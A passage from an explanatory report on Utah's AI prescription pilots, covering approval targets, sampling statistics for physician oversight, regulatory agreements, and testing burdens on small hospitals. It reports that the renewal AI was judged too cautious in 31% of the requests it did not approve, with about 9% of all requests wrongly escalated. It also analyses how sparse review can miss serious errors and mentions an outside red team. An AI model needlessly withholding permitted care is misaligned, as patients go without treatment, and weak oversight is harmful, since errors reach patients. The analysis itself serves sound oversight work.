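| 3 | All later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every escalation or side effect | Not stated |

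To move to the next stage, Nolla must meet targets that include 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. It also needs the state's written approval.

A sample of 100 patients is too small to show precisely whether the AI meets the first target. If physicians agreed with 90% of its prescriptions overall, it would have about a 6% chance of reaching 95 out of 100. If they agreed with exactly 95%, it would fall short about 38% of the time. Meeting the safety target also wouldn't rule out serious adverse events. By the rule of three, 100 patients without one would be compatible with a true rate of up to 3%, and 500 patients with a rate of up to 0.6%.

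Agreement is also an imperfect measure of accuracy. The physicians judge a prescription that the AI has already written, so automation bias could make them agree too readily. In a harder test, some of them would choose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice.

Errors become much harder to find in the third stage. Suppose the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and five contain a serious error. A 10% sample would include at least one of those five in only about 41% of months. The review of every side effect may reveal other errors, but only after they have affected a patient.

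The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) gives patients some protection. Nolla may not use its terms of service to exclude liability for harm that the AI's output causes, and an injured patient can still sue under any law the agreement does not waive. Nolla may not sell patients' data. The agreement states that it is not an endorsement by the state.

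### What an earlier pilot found

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports on the first five months of Utah's prescription-renewal pilot with Doctronic, which began in January 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review each recommendation agreed 91% of the time. When the first physician didn't agree, they asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the request. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate.

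The AI did not approve the remaining 28% of requests, and physicians thought it had been too cautious in 31% of these. Taking both kinds of decision together, the first physician agreed with the AI about 85% of the time:

0.72 × 91% + 0.28 × 69% = about 85%

All of these figures are lower than the match of more than 99% that the state's commerce department had cited. If Doctronic had to meet Nolla's 95% target, the result would depend on how agreement is defined, because it would pass on the 97% figure and fail on the other two. The reviewing physicians work for Doctronic, and the state has started an independent review.

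Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz says the company can adjust the system to approve more renewals. This would save some patients an unnecessary wait, since physicians judged that about 9% of all requests were wrongly escalated. But the system could then approve some requests that needed a doctor, so the company should repeat the safety checks after any such change.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy assesses roughly the first three months in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. An outside red team had found potential vulnerabilities, but the office judged that the guardrails greatly limited the risk to typical users. It did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because most measures of benefit are due in later phases.

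### The arguments over prescribing without a doctor

Supporters argue that without AI prescriptions, patients often face a long wait or get no treatment. Medical Economics (2026) cites a projected US shortage of up to 86,000 physicians by 2036, and survey data in which new patients in major cities waited about 26 days for an appointment. Fadul says that dermatologists who see fewer routine acne cases would have more time for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports hopes that AI will save patients money and time, particularly in rural areas.

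Acne is also a sensible place to start. Nolla describes it as well understood and low risk, and tested its system on more than 10,000 cases before the launch. Waiting for perfect evidence may also leave patients without treatment.

Critics worry about errors and misuse. Sunil quotes Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania as saying that Utah has in effect given a medical licence to something that is not human. He and other experts don't necessarily oppose AI prescribing, but they want it to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Doctronic's AI for prescription renewals gets OK from Utah, stirs some debate* (2026) also reports concern that automation could weaken the relationship between patients and doctors.

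In April 2026 Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot, which the board had learned about only after the launch. The state replied that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*. The board and the state have since formed a working group, and board members helped develop the acne pilot.

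The acne pilot's gradual design addresses some of the critics' concerns, if the state is willing to stop the pilot. But good results would support AI prescribing only for similar patients and drugs, so each expansion would need its own test. Fadul hopes to offer the service to patients aged 13 and over and sees promise in treating urinary infections and flu. Nolla is also exploring birth control, where a wrong prescription could cause a blood clot.

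Neither pilot appears to compare its patients with similar people who saw a doctor or waited for an appointment. Without that comparison, Utah may learn how often physicians agree with the AI, but not whether patients are better off.

### How earlier expectations turned out

In its report on the 2024 survey, John Snow Labs predicted that people and AI would keep working together. So far they have, but the prediction was too vague to be of much use. It would be correct whether a doctor approved every prescription or checked 10% of them a month later. A more useful forecast would specify what share of outputs a person will check, for which tasks and by when.

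The AI in Utah's renewal pilot was expected to start deciding without direct human oversight after 250 reviewed cases, according to Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot*. Seven months after the launch, physicians were still reviewing every decision, possibly because the state was being careful or because the pilot had fewer patients than planned.

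Accounts of the next phase also differ. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a plan for physicians to review all of the next 1,000 patients' cases afterwards, while Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check 10% of cases.

Some changes came sooner than researchers expected. Stanford was using an LLM to check ChatEHR's summaries only a year after Tam and colleagues had called LLM judges problematic. Hospitals may therefore hand text checking over to LLMs faster than treatment decisions.

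Predictions about who will set the rules are particularly uncertain. Jain, a speaker at an event covered by AJMC (2026), called the current situation "the Wild West" and would not predict whether companies, states or the federal government would end up governing AI.

### Can small and rural hospitals keep up?

Nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, according to *New guidance on responsible use of AI*. These hospitals are more likely to buy ready-made tools and trust the vendor's assurances, and they may lack the resources for an independent bias check. The article suggests that the Joint Commission's guidance may be only an aspiration for many hospitals.

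Automated testing would save clinicians' time, but software can't test a summary tool if the hospital has no way to run test cases through it. In Qventus' survey *Beyond the Pilot* (2026), 74% of respondents named dependence on their EHR vendor as a top barrier to putting AI into practice, and a quarter lacked a clear process for measuring how well AI performed. Qventus sells AI to hospitals, so it benefits from the impression that they need help.

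Shared testing looks more promising. If clinicians spend ten minutes on each of 300 summaries, the work takes 50 hours. Twenty hospitals that use the same tool could split this into two and a half hours each and share the cost of a red team. Hospitals in larger systems can already share testing this way.

A shared test would not find faults in one hospital's data connection, so each hospital would still need a small test of its own. Thirty local cases would be enough to find some problems but not others:

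| Share of patients the fault affects | Chance that it appears at least once in 30 cases |
|---|---|
| 50% | Almost 100% |
| 10% | 96% |
| 1% | 26% |

A small test would probably have revealed missing pathology reports like those at Saint-Luc if reviewers had compared the summaries with the full record. It could easily miss a rare drug error, which the larger shared test would help to catch.

Vendors are best placed to run guardrails and retest a tool after every update, because they can do it once for all their customers. A small hospital will usually have to rely on them. But a vendor that tests its own product has a reason to report good results, so the hospital should ask for the test cases, the number of serious errors and notice of any changes. Several small hospitals negotiating together would be more likely to get these.

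The Joint Commission's certification is open to critical access hospitals, but it doesn't identify which products are safe. Brian Sterud, chief information officer of Faith Regional Health Services, says in Censinet's announcement that rural systems face the same pressure to adopt AI as the largest ones, without the same budgets or staffing. The American Hospital Association wants payments for AI to cover more than the software, including the time clinicians spend validating it. Until such funding exists, a small hospital could reduce this work by using fewer tools and delaying the adoption of agents that can act without approval.
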